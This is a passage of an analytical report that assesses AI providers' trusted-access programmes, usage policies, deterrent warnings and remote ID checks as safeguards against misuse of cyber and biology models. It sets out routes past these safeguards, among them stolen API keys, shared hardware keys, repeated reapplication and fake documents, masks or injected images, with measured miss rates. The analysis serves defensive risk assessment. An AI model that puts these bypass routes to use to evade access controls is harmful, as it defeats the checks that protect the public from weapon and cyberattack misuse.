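The promises are in a participant addendum, a contract that OpenAI attaches to the application form for organisations. The customer guarantees that its answers are true and agrees to report any important change. It may use the models only for authorised defensive work by its own staff and may not share its credentials. If it suspects that somebody else is using them, it must tell OpenAI immediately. If a breach leads to claims by third parties, the customer pays, and the liability limits in its main contract don't apply. A bank has good reason to take that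 clause seriously, but a shell company with no assets can ignore it, so the contract most strongly deters customers who are probably the least likely to misuse the models.

The duty to report resembles an operator's response to an alarm, except that the customer has to notice the problem without an alarm. On the same form, OpenAI writes that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse and that they work in combination with its other cyber safeguards.

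The API weakens the link between the person who passed the check and the person using the model. A program usually identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has copied it. According to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, customers couldn't automate their work if every API call needed a touch of the hardware key, but if some calls don't need one, somebody who steals a session can use the model. In its instructions for API customers, OpenAI asks for the right project, key, model name and setting, and doesn't mention a hardware key for individual requests. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a thief would also have to send requests from a listed address, a condition OpenAI doesn't mention for its other models.

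The hardware-key rule covers individuals, even though they get the least access. Organisations with Red must use single sign-on, and how well this resists phishing depends on how they set up their own login system.

### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic has asked some Claude users for identification since April 2026. Under its *Identity verification on Claude*, they show a physical government ID to Persona and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic later extended the check to businesses, which give a legal name, an address and a registration number. It may ask for verification when someone uses certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks, in what it calls "a few use cases". The check has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 for any attempt at misuse that doesn't trigger it, and outsiders can't tell which attempts those are because Anthropic doesn't list the use cases.

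Security professionals who want fewer blocks can apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. It had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply, and there is no default limit on the number of users in an organisation.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and the writing of exploits, for up to 75 people in an approved organisation.
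- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids. It covers up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government.

Anthropic asks for stronger evidence of purpose at higher tiers. Applicants for Defense Access describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must document its organisation's security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without an accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or similar document. Anthropic asks for links to registries that it can check itself, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. OpenAI and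 Google describe their reviews in much more general terms.

Organisations applying for Red Team Access also attest that they have phishing-resistant login, control over staff devices, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks on employees. Anthropic doesn't explain how it would detect a false attestation. Its software does enforce some conditions. A workspace, a separate area within a customer's API account, stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, and if an organisation exceeds its number of seats, all its workspaces lose the special access. API keys for Defense Access have to expire within seven days, which makes a stolen key less useful. The higher tiers don't allow API keys, and Defense Access won't either from 15 December 2026.

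Two features of Defense Access look weak on paper. On a Team plan, approval covers every user, so everyone the organisation adds gets access after one applicant's ID check and one business check. A rejected applicant can also apply again after seven days. With two days for each decision, that allows about 40 applications a year. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly succeeding and the outcomes were independent, the chance of getting in would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The 5% is invented, and Anthropic may well recognise a returning applicant, but it announces no limit on the number of applications.

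In August 2026 Anthropic announced a way to share some of the same capabilities without judging anyone's purpose. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it argued that direct access, where a user can steer the model, is the riskiest arrangement. Customers of certain security tools therefore receive a finished product, such as a suggested patch, and can't prompt the Mythos 5 model that produced it. This is closer to the swing elbow than to a work permit, since the equipment restricts what people can do whoever they are. The restriction depends on the tool keeping the model within its task. A list of flaws is also still useful to an attacker if the same code runs on other people's computers.

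### Google's reliance on its partners

Google keeps its cyber model away from ordinary customers. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a limited pilot for governments and trusted partners in July and launched the larger Fairwind Program in September. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, counted more than 650 partners. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners agree to give access only to their internal security teams, to use phishing-resistant login for each user, to track what employees do, and not to share or resell access. Google vets the organisation and relies on it to control individual users. Google doesn't describe any software that would enforce the partner's promises.

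### Access control as the main safeguard in biology

OpenAI relies on vetting most heavily in the life sciences. Its early *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gave selected institutions more detailed answers on research that could also have harmful uses, while filters still blocked anything associated with weapons. OpenAI relies on vetting even more for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-science research. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and it describes the trusted-access structure as the "primary safeguard". OpenAI still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. Unlike OpenAI's widely available models, however, GPT-Rosalind has no automated monitor that blocks unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI looks for misuse after granting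 access and can then restrict or revoke that access.

The model is capable enough for this to matter. OpenAI rates it "High" for biological and chemical risk under its own framework. It scored 53% on questions about mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols, compared with 44% for the general model GPT-5.5.

Suppose the missing real-time filter would have had a PFD of 0.1. Leaving it out would then make a harmful answer ten times as likely among people who get into the programme with bad intentions. To compensate, OpenAI would have to admit a tenth as many such people as it would with the filter on. That is conceivable, because the programme admits a small number of organisations and OpenAI reviews their mission, intended use and governance. But the system card doesn't report the share of unsuitable applicants who pass the review, which is the figure needed to tell whether the review compensates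 for the missing filter.

GPT-Rosalind now has two access tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery is for everyday scientific work, while Research is for frontier biology and includes a newer model. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly. It evidently treats extra vetting as a reason to monitor less, so someone wrongly approved for Research would also be less likely to be caught later.

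OpenAI has a separate form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for researchers who want fewer restrictions on its general models. Applicants declare that their organisation has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for those threats. They must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These precautions are sensible, but applicants confirm most of them to OpenAI by ticking boxes.

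Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, is invite-only and reduces biology safeguards for vetted researchers, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). For other users of the Fable 5.1 model, a classifier (a program that sorts requests by risk) may pass biology questions to a different model. Anthropic invites organisations to register their interest in verification for life-science work (*Claude Mythos access*). It has also reduced the need for special access, because an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards cut such diversions by about 85%, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

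Approval in one field doesn't relax the safeguards in another. Anthropic's cyber programme leaves the biology filters on, and GPT-Rosalind refuses the same cyber requests as GPT-5.5. An impostor who wants help in both fields would have to get approval for each separately.

### What passing the checks proves

| Programme | Evidence of a real person | Evidence at each login | Evidence of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
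| Daybreak, individuals | Government ID | Hardware key | Stated use, reviewed |
| Daybreak, organisations | Business check, applicant's ID | Employer's single sign-on (Red) | Stated use, reviewed |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Government ID, plus a business check for organisations | Multi-factor login, attested | Description of the work |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Business check, applicant's ID | Phishing-resistant login, attested | Accreditations, certificates or redacted reports |
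| GPT-Rosalind | Business check | Customer's own controls | Review of mission, use and governance |
| Google Fairwind | Background check on the organisation | Phishing-resistant login, by agreement | Organisation's record |

The individual route into Daybreak has the strongest evidence about logins. A remote thief who tricks a member out of a password can't sign in without the member's physical key. But the key proves only that someone has it, so a member can give it to an accomplice with the other login details, and the accomplice's login will look the same to OpenAI.

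When an organisation applies for access, the provider checks the company and the applicant, but often not the other people who will use the model. The customer's administrator decides who else gets access. An employee who turns to misuse would still pass every check, because they have a real name, a real job and an authorised login.

Professional certificates are good evidence that an applicant is not a lone novice, since novices don't have them and would need time and money to get them. They are weaker evidence of good intentions. A certificate in offensive security shows that its holder can break into computers, so anyone who passes this check and then misuses the model is a skilled attacker. The rule that someone must authorise each security test in advance addresses purpose more directly, but the provider sees only a confirmation that such a procedure exists.

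### How the programmes compare with a protection layer

The programmes can count as a layer only in scenarios where the attacker needs a restricted model or a model that refuses less. Someone who uses an ordinary account to ask for help with a crime may never apply for special access, so the programmes would play no part. Where the attacker does need that access, the programmes meet the CCPS requirement of functionality, at least on paper, because software withholds the access until somebody approves it.

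Access security is the programmes' best feature. In Daybreak, only the owner of an API organisation can enable the setting for a project. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or bypass the hardware key, so persuading them doesn't help an attacker. Someone who has lost their keys has to use a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours. Anthropic's automatic shut-off when an organisation exceeds its seats is a similar control. Fairwind and GPT-Rosalind leave more to the customer, whose administrators have to remove people who no longer need access.

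All of the programmes do badly on independence, because approval also relaxes the filters. Monitoring can partly make up for this. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, but it has loosened that rule. An early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't keep prompts and answers. Later Anthropic told them to set up a separate workspace with retention on. Since October, organisations with an exemption for certain models have been able to take part without retention. Protection against misuse by these organisations therefore depends more on the decision to grant them access.

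Management of change is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic gave Defense Access customers about two months to move to stricter login. It also promised existing members, in an early October version of its programme page, that they would keep access under their old terms. That is considerate to customers, but people under different rules then use the programme at the same time, and one PFD can't describe them all. OpenAI has had to withdraw access from some Blue members after a technical fault in its verification process.

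The remaining attributes (auditability, reliability and integrity) need records. Google requires its partners to track employee use, and Anthropic's console shows administrators which workspaces meet the settings. Both provide evidence of customers' compliance, but none of the three companies states in its programme description what share of false applicants it rejects. An analyst relying only on documents would therefore have to enter a probability of failure on demand of 1.

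### Privacy, wrongful refusals and unequal access

The checks also burden honest users. In Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, analysts expected Anthropic to have trouble defending its privacy promises and the fairness of its appeals, and to lose some frustrated users. They also said that a simple query carries little risk and hardly justifies an ID check. Anthropic says it asks for the minimum, doesn't train models on the data, and leaves the ID and selfie images with Persona, where Anthropic staff can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic also said that Persona had to delete the data within set limits. The later version omits that sentence and refers readers to the privacy policy.

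Wrongful refusals are hard to put right at OpenAI. A forum user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture of an ID instead of a photograph of the document, found that the organisation could no longer apply, and was told that a rejected attempt can make an organisation ineligible to try again. OpenAI says that people it rejects keep the access they already had, but its support staff won't explain the checks behind a Daybreak decision. This secrecy hinders forgers, but it also makes it hard for honest applicants to work out why they were refused. Anthropic is more forgiving. It allows several attempts at the ID check, provides an appeal form for banned accounts, and accepts fresh applications to its cyber programme. The extra attempts help impostors as well as honest people.

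Some people can't get access at all. Daybreak isn't available in every region, individuals can't apply for the higher tiers at either OpenAI or Anthropic, and the academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is only for laboratories at US universities. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined its cyber programme, eight of which were banks or investment firms. Anthropic also considers two factors that an honest security firm may be unable to change. It asks whether a government could compel the applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

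OpenAI says it doesn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers objective criteria such as identity checks, which it hopes to automate, and has committed $10 million in credits for defenders. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security and offers the finished outputs of its strongest models to people who can't get direct access. The two companies' approaches differ. An automatic ID check treats a freelancer and a bank alike but reveals little about what either wants to do. A review of accreditations and client references gives better evidence of purpose but favours people who already have a career and an employer.

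Forrester expects some users who dislike the checks to switch to providers that don't ask for ID, or to run a model on their own computers. Would-be misusers can do the same if a model without checks is good enough for their purpose. In that case, the access programme reduces misuse of one company's model more than it reduces overall harm.

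## Experiments on whether rules and warnings deter

Someone with an ordinary account can use an AI model without going through any access programme. They are subject to the provider's usage policy, which forbids most kinds of serious misuse but can't block a request.

### What the policies forbid and who reads them

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using Claude to develop weapons, break into computers without the owner's permission, disrupt power grids or medical devices, or run scams. It also prohibits getting around the controls by spreading malicious activity over several accounts, coming back under another account after a ban, or tricking the model into giving harmful answers. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close the account.

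OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are shorter but similar. They prohibit weapons development, malicious cyber activity and attempts to bypass OpenAI's safeguards, and people who break them may lose access. They also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", which is more likely to discourage an honest researcher than a criminal. OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to looking for violations instead. It now asks for advance approval only in some cases, such as law-enforcement uses and services that give other people direct access to its models.

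Users can accept such rules without seeing them. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which include the usage policy, people agree to the terms by accessing the service. The terms may bind someone who has never opened them, but they can't deter that person unless they know or guess what the terms contain. In the worst cases, such as asking for help with a nerve agent, people probably already know the request is forbidden, so getting more of them to read the policy might not deter many more.

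The most detailed survey of these policies, Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (April 2024), collected the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different prohibitions. All 30 banned illegal content, but only seven explicitly mentioned weapons. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibitions, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi the shortest, with six. Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules. Those who publish their models for download can't easily see what people do with them, yet their policies had slightly more prohibitions on average (24.5, compared with 20 for the others). One of Klyman's explanations is that a ban has fewer drawbacks for a developer that can't enforce it against individuals anyway.

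Klyman expects policies to restrain companies, which worry about legal risk, but not to change the average individual's behaviour very much. This is plausible, but the survey of developers' written policies doesn't measure how users behaved.

### Where a rule can enter the calculation

A usage policy can help only by deterring misuse. It gets a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1, because the scenario begins with someone who has decided to break it.

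If a policy or warning prevents a fraction *d* of the attempts that would otherwise have happened, then

initiating event frequency with the warning = frequency without it × (1 − *d*)

The analyst needs evidence for *d*. Criminologists have measured something close to it in randomised experiments, by showing a warning to only some of the people who are about to break a rule or have just broken one.

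### Warning banners for computer intruders

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for strangers to break into, some of which showed a warning banner once an intruder was inside. They ran the experiment twice, first with 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions, then with 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions. The banner made intrusions shorter, but it didn't reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately. On repeat visits, the effect on length was weaker for computers with a fast connection, which are presumably worth more to an intruder.

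In a 2017 follow-up experiment, Testa, Maimon and colleagues found that a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders looked around the system or changed file permissions, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, reviewed this group of studies and reported no effect on the number of first or repeated intrusions. They also relayed the serious criticism that there is no way to distinguish human intruders from automated programs in these experiments. Programs don't read banners, so if many intrusions were automated, the results understate the effect on people. The same problem would arise with AI models, since someone who sends requests through a script may never see a warning meant for people.

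A LOPA analyst would read these results as a *d* of about zero. Shorter intrusions might still limit the damage, as a mitigative measure does. Similarly, someone who sees a warning halfway through a conversation with a model may ask fewer questions. That helps if the task needs many answers, but not if they already have the one they wanted.

According to START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, Maimon thought the findings would apply to most computers but not to government or bank networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers. Those hackers are closer to the skilled attackers who matter most in severe cases of AI misuse.

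### Warnings before a forbidden website

Warnings did better in a series of Australian experiments, where people saw them before they had done anything illegal. The researchers ran a real fitness website for young men and placed an advertisement on it for a fake pornography site. Visitors who clicked either went straight to the site's front page or saw a warning first. The researchers counted how many tried to enter.

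The first experiment used pornography with young-looking adults as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material, for legal and ethical reasons. Of 100 men who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter. Of 180 men who saw a message about either police monitoring or criminal law, 50% did.

In the second experiment, the site offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 528 visitors to one of three groups. The warning, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, stated that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime.

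| Group | Visitors | Went on to the front page | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 96 | 61 (60%) |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 | 76 (43%) |
| Text and animation | 249 | 117 | 94 (38%) |

The text warning lowered the share who tried to enter by 28%, and the animated version by 37%. The difference between the two versions wasn't statistically significant.

The warning mostly removed men who weren't very interested. As the middle column shows, 64% of the unwarned men who reached the front page tried to enter, compared with about 79% of those who had first clicked past a warning.

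*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared threats with offers of help in a third experiment. About three quarters of the unwarned men tried to enter, against 35% to 47% of those who saw one of three messages. The unwarned group had 100 members and behaved almost identically to the unwarned group of the same size in the first experiment. If the researchers used the same men in both comparisons, the two results aren't fully independent.

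These are good experiments because participants were randomly assigned to see a warning or not, and didn't know that anyone was watching. But the unwarned groups saw no extra page, so part of the effect may come from the interruption rather than the threat. Messages offering help also worked, which fits that explanation, although they may also work for other reasons. If the interruption does matter, a provider that wants to discourage casual misuse could get some of the benefit from any page that makes users stop and confirm.

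These visitors were very different from someone planning an attack with an AI model. They had come to read about fitness, clicked on an advertisement and could give up without losing anything. The warning also filled the whole screen at the moment of decision, and they had to respond to it before continuing. A usage policy behind a link gets much less attention, so the *d* from these experiments is too high for a policy on its own. It is a better estimate for a warning that appears when a user makes a forbidden request.

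### Millions of warnings on one site

Pornhub has done something similar on a much larger scale. Its owner, Aylo, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*. Since February 2021, British users who search for one of these terms have seen a warning that such material is illegal and a link to a counselling service. In March 2022 the site added a simple chatbot. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted about 4.4 million warnings up to the summer of 2023.

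In a year of detailed records, nearly 2.2 million browser sessions triggered at least one warning, and 82% of those triggered only one. The share of all searches that triggered the warning fell from about 0.10% in July 2021 to 0.08% in July 2022, and was 0.09% in July 2023, when Aylo switched the chatbot off. Scanlan and colleagues conclude that the project deterred some users.

That may be true, but the figures can't give a value for *d*. There are no data from before the first warning, so nobody can tell how many searches there would have been without it. The records also follow browser sessions rather than people, so someone who cleared their cookies after each warning would look like several people who had each stopped after one. Others may have learned which search terms to avoid. When the chatbot came back in August 2023, the share of banned searches was not statistically different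 from the share before there was a chatbot, although the researchers had only a few weeks of data.

In about 5,600 sessions, a quarter of one percent of those with a warning, users kept triggering warnings, which apparently had no effect on what they searched for. If one success is enough for a disaster, those users could account for most of the risk.

### Police adverts for would-be attackers

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a game player's connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks cheaply to people with no technical skill. From about the end of 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts to tell people looking for booters that the attacks were illegal.

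Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used decoy servers to compare attacks on British and American targets before and after warning adverts ran in Britain. During 2017, attacks rose in both countries, with trend slopes of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. Attacks on Britain started to grow again after a spike in August 2018. The researchers believed that the adverts had dissuaded new customers, which would explain why attacks on Britain stopped increasing but didn't fall sharply.

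This comparison is less reliable than a randomised experiment, because only one country had the adverts and something else may have changed there. In December 2017, for instance, a court sentenced people behind a booter called vDOS. Attacks on Britain then dropped by an estimated 20% for three weeks, while attacks on the United States hardly changed. The sentencing could explain the start of the gap between the countries, but not the gap in the following months.

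A larger study didn't replicate this success. Moneva and Leukfeldt examined seven advertising campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. Using records of about two million attacks, they compared the change in attacks with the change in six similar countries without adverts. The results were mixed, and they concluded that the campaigns weren't clearly effective in the short term. One difficulty is that the records show the victim's location, not the attacker's. In one booter's logs, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, so Dutch adverts wouldn't have reached about half of the attackers. Google ended the Norwegian campaign early for allegedly breaking its advertising rules.

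### From fewer attempts to less harm

The experiments suggest that a prominent, well-timed warning can deter between a quarter and a half of casual rule-breakers, but there is no good evidence that it works on determined ones. Suppose an AI provider's warning prevents 40% of casual attempts and no determined ones. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| | Casual | Determined | Together |
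|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year without the warning | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Attempts per year with the warning | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Chance that an attempt ends in serious harm | 0.001 | 0.05 | |
| Serious harms per year without the warning | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Serious harms per year with the warning | 0.054 | 0.50 | 0.554 |

Attempts fall by 36%, but expected harm falls by only 6%, because casual users cause about 15% of the harm in this example, and 40% of 15% is 6%. Even a warning that stopped every casual user would reduce harm by only 15%, whereas a protection layer with a PFD of 0.1 reduces it by 90%.

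An analyst who entered *d* = 0.36 for everyone would wrongly apply the average fall in attempts to people the warning doesn't affect, and would get 0.38 harms per year instead of 0.554. The analyst has to estimate *d* separately for each attacker class, as with the PFD of an identity check.

Even the 36% fall would usually disappear in a LOPA, because analysts round frequencies much more coarsely than that.

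Warnings are more useful where many casual users each do some harm, as with harassment or fake sexual images of classmates. If every attempt in the example were equally harmful, 36% fewer attempts would mean 36% less harm. That's a good reason to show warnings, since they take little effort to add. Warnings don't help much against threats such as a biological attack, where almost all of the expected harm comes from a few capable people.

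### When misusers go elsewhere

Some people who give up on one model may switch to another, so an estimate of public harm has to include any harm they do with the second model.

In the example, the warning prevents 36 casual attempts a year and therefore 0.036 serious harms. If half of those 36 attempts move to another model and are just as dangerous there, the public gets half the benefit, or 0.018. If the other model has weaker safeguards and each attempt is twice as likely to cause harm, the benefit is zero. Beyond that point the warning does more harm than good. In general, with a share *s* of the deterred attempts moving to a model where they are *r* times as dangerous, the fraction of the benefit that remains is

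1 − *s* × *r*

The warning experiments can't be used to estimate *s*. The Australian researchers didn't track the men who turned back. On Pornhub, users whose first search was a banned one typically stayed and watched legal videos, but Scanlan and colleagues couldn't tell whether they also went to other websites or the dark web.

The booter market provides better evidence, although the cause there was police action, not a warning. In December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of several booters, and two of the three largest closed. The third ended up with about 60% of the market, and the following March one of the closed services returned under a similar name. Even so, Collier and colleagues estimated that total attacks were 32% lower for ten weeks, so many customers evidently didn't switch to another service, or didn't do so immediately. Collier and colleagues also saw signs that attackers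 were switching to a method the decoy servers couldn't record, so the true fall may have been smaller.

Switching to another AI model is probably easier than finding a new booter after a police raid, because people can find popular models with a web search and download others. But *r* may be well below 1 if the alternatives are less capable. Novices need more help than experts, so they lose more by moving to a weaker model, and displacement may undo less of the benefit among them.

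### Counting the same deterrent twice

The formula with *d* requires the frequency without the warning, which an AI provider will rarely have. OpenAI's record of changes to its usage rules goes back to February 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so any count of misuse attempts on ChatGPT already excludes people the rules deterred.

Suppose the provider in the example logs 64 attempts in a year. That count already reflects the warning's effect, so the correct frequency is 64. An analyst who multiplies it by 0.64 to account for the warning counts the effect twice and gets 41. To find how many casual attempts there would be without the warning, the analyst would divide the 54 logged casual attempts by 0.6, which gives 90.

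Deterrence should get separate credit only if the starting frequency comes from a time or place without the deterrent, or if the provider is adding a new one. A frequency taken from another company's abuse reports probably already reflects some deterrence from that company's policy.

A provider could measure the effect of a warning by repeating the Australian experiment on its own service. It would randomly show users who make a forbidden request either a warning or an ordinary refusal, then count how many try again in the following month. A third group could see a neutral page that also needs a click, to separate the effect of the threat from that of the interruption. The count would have to include attempts from new accounts, since a warned user may come back under another name, and it would miss users who moved to a competitor. Because the usage policy applies to all three groups, the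 experiment could measure the effect of the warning but not of the policy itself.

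## Laboratory tests and market prices for identity checks

Unlike a warning, an identity check can turn away someone who has already decided to misuse a model, so it is more likely to have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 1. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many impostors get past Persona's ID checks. But US government laboratories have tested comparable products from many vendors, using volunteers, fake identity cards and silicone masks.

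### What happens to a document and a selfie

A remote identity check generally has three core parts, according to Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*: one examines the document, one compares faces, and one looks for fakes held up to the camera. Many services add a search for duplicates and other warning signs. After an applicant photographs an ID and takes a selfie, the service typically does the following:

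1. Document authenticity. Software looks for the security features of a genuine document and compares the printed details with the barcode or machine-readable strip. The service may also look up the name and number in official records.
2. Face match. Software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.
3. Liveness test. Software judges whether the selfie shows a live person or a *presentation attack*, such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask. An active test asks the applicant to blink or turn their head, while a passive test only analyses the image.
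4. Duplicate and risk signals. The service looks for the same face or device under another name, and for signs of fraud such as a phone number that recently changed hands.

Each part can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* lets through a fake or an impostor, and a *false rejection* turns away a genuine applicant. In face matching, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these false positives and false negatives, respectively. Only the false acceptance rate could become a PFD, but vendors can usually lower it by accepting more false rejections, so either rate is hard to interpret without the other.

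False rejections also affect security indirectly. If 10,000 people apply, ten of them impostors, and a check gets 10% of each group wrong, it rejects nine impostors and 999 honest people. Because over 99% of the people rejected are honest, the provider has a good reason to let them try again, which gives the impostors another try too.

### Fake documents

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 12 document-checking systems in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, using 1,000 genuine state ID cards and 1,000 fakes. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, performance depended on which state had issued the card and which phone photographed it. DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%. It withheld the detailed figures to avoid helping fraudsters, but Arun Vemury of DHS called the error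 rates "quite large" (Biometric Update, *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*).

DHS released more in 2025, when it repeated the exercise as the Remote Identity Validation Rally. It tested seven unnamed document checkers on ID cards from Maryland and California and on fakes from a DHS investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* gives these results:

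- Five of the seven accepted too many fakes to meet the DHS minimum, and four rejected too many genuine cards. Only one met the minimum on both.
- One system rejected just 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of the fakes.
- Another rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted over 10% of the fakes, so a fake had a better chance of passing than a real card.

If each attempt has a 13.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 36%, though a forgery that fails once may well fail again. The better products could support a PFD of 0.1 for a single attempt with a fake of this kind. But DHS doesn't name the products, so the results don't show how well Persona performs. The results also cover only two states' cards, while an AI company has to check documents from many countries.

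### Face matching and liveness

Face matching is the most reliable component. In the Demonstration, DHS made over 500,000 comparisons between different people, and 63% of the systems rejected random impostors more than 99.99% of the time. Biometric Update reported that impostors with demographics similar to their victim's succeeded ten times as often.

The 2025 Rally produced a similar result. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers and 16 vendors took part in this part of the test. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met all the DHS minimums, while three rejected more than half of the genuine users. The median system's false match rate was 11 times as high for demographically similar impostors as for random ones,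 and only seven systems kept it at an acceptable level. The vendor Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 of these harder comparisons, or one in 5,000. These comparisons are more relevant to security because an impostor is unlikely to choose a document at random.

Liveness test results vary much more. The Demonstration's testers made more than 1,200 presentation attacks on 21 systems. Four systems stopped every attack, and the median system missed 2% of printouts and screens, but the worst missed 88%. In the Rally, three of six active systems met the DHS minimum for catching attacks, but only one of 12 passive systems did, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from Identy.io missed none,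 according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, but it rejected about 6% of genuine users.

NIST ran a larger test of passive software in 2023, with 82 algorithms and about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports how many attacks each algorithm missed when set to reject 1% of genuine images. NIST kept the nature of the harder attacks secret.

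| Attempt to impersonate someone | Images | Best algorithm's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% |

These figures overstate how well any single product performs, because different algorithms did best against different attacks. Missing none of 207 images is also compatible with a true miss rate of about 1.4%. Since an attacker can choose the method, the 13% for the hardest attack is a better guide to the PFD than an average over all five. A provider can lower that figure by rejecting more genuine images, but the best algorithm had to reject 20% of them to miss only 1% of type 4 attacks. Combining the scores of four algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation.

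Settings that work in a laboratory may work less well in ordinary use. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems on genuine selfies from 634 volunteers, after each vendor had set its product to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office light with staff guiding the volunteers, seven systems kept rejections below 3% on all three phone models. Only four did when volunteers took their own pictures with an automated app, and only one did in dim light. One product rejected nobody in office light but 66% of iPhone users in dim light. The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether bad lighting also lets more fakes through. But a provider that loses customers by rejecting genuine users will be tempted to loosen the threshold or allow more attempts, and either would raise the PFD.

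### AI-generated faces and documents

All the liveness results above cover physical fakes in front of a camera. In an *injection attack*, the attacker feeds a digital image or video into the process as if it had come from the camera. Generative AI has made convincing images much easier to produce. Ngan and colleagues excluded injection attacks from their test.

In the NIST standard for identity proofing, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63A-4), Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025) warn that every type of remote check is in some way vulnerable to injection, including a live video call with a trained employee. They think liveness tests and live document capture make these attacks harder but can't stop them all. Under the guidelines, a provider must look for signs that the images come from a real camera and test its software against available forgeries. If clients ask, it must also tell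 them how often the software misses forgeries. The guidelines set a maximum miss rate for physical fakes but not for these forgeries.

European rules now require independent tests of injection detection under the technical specification CEN/TS 18099, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). The paper introduces a public dataset of phone-sensor readings from selfie sessions, to help detect images that didn't come from a person holding a phone. The dataset's attacks are simplified stand-ins for real ones, and the researchers acknowledge that their benchmark isn't a full evaluation under the specification.

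The miss rates for masks and printouts therefore can't serve as PFDs for AI-generated images. An analyst would have to treat injection as a separate route, with a PFD of 1 until the provider has proper test results.

### NIST's assurance levels

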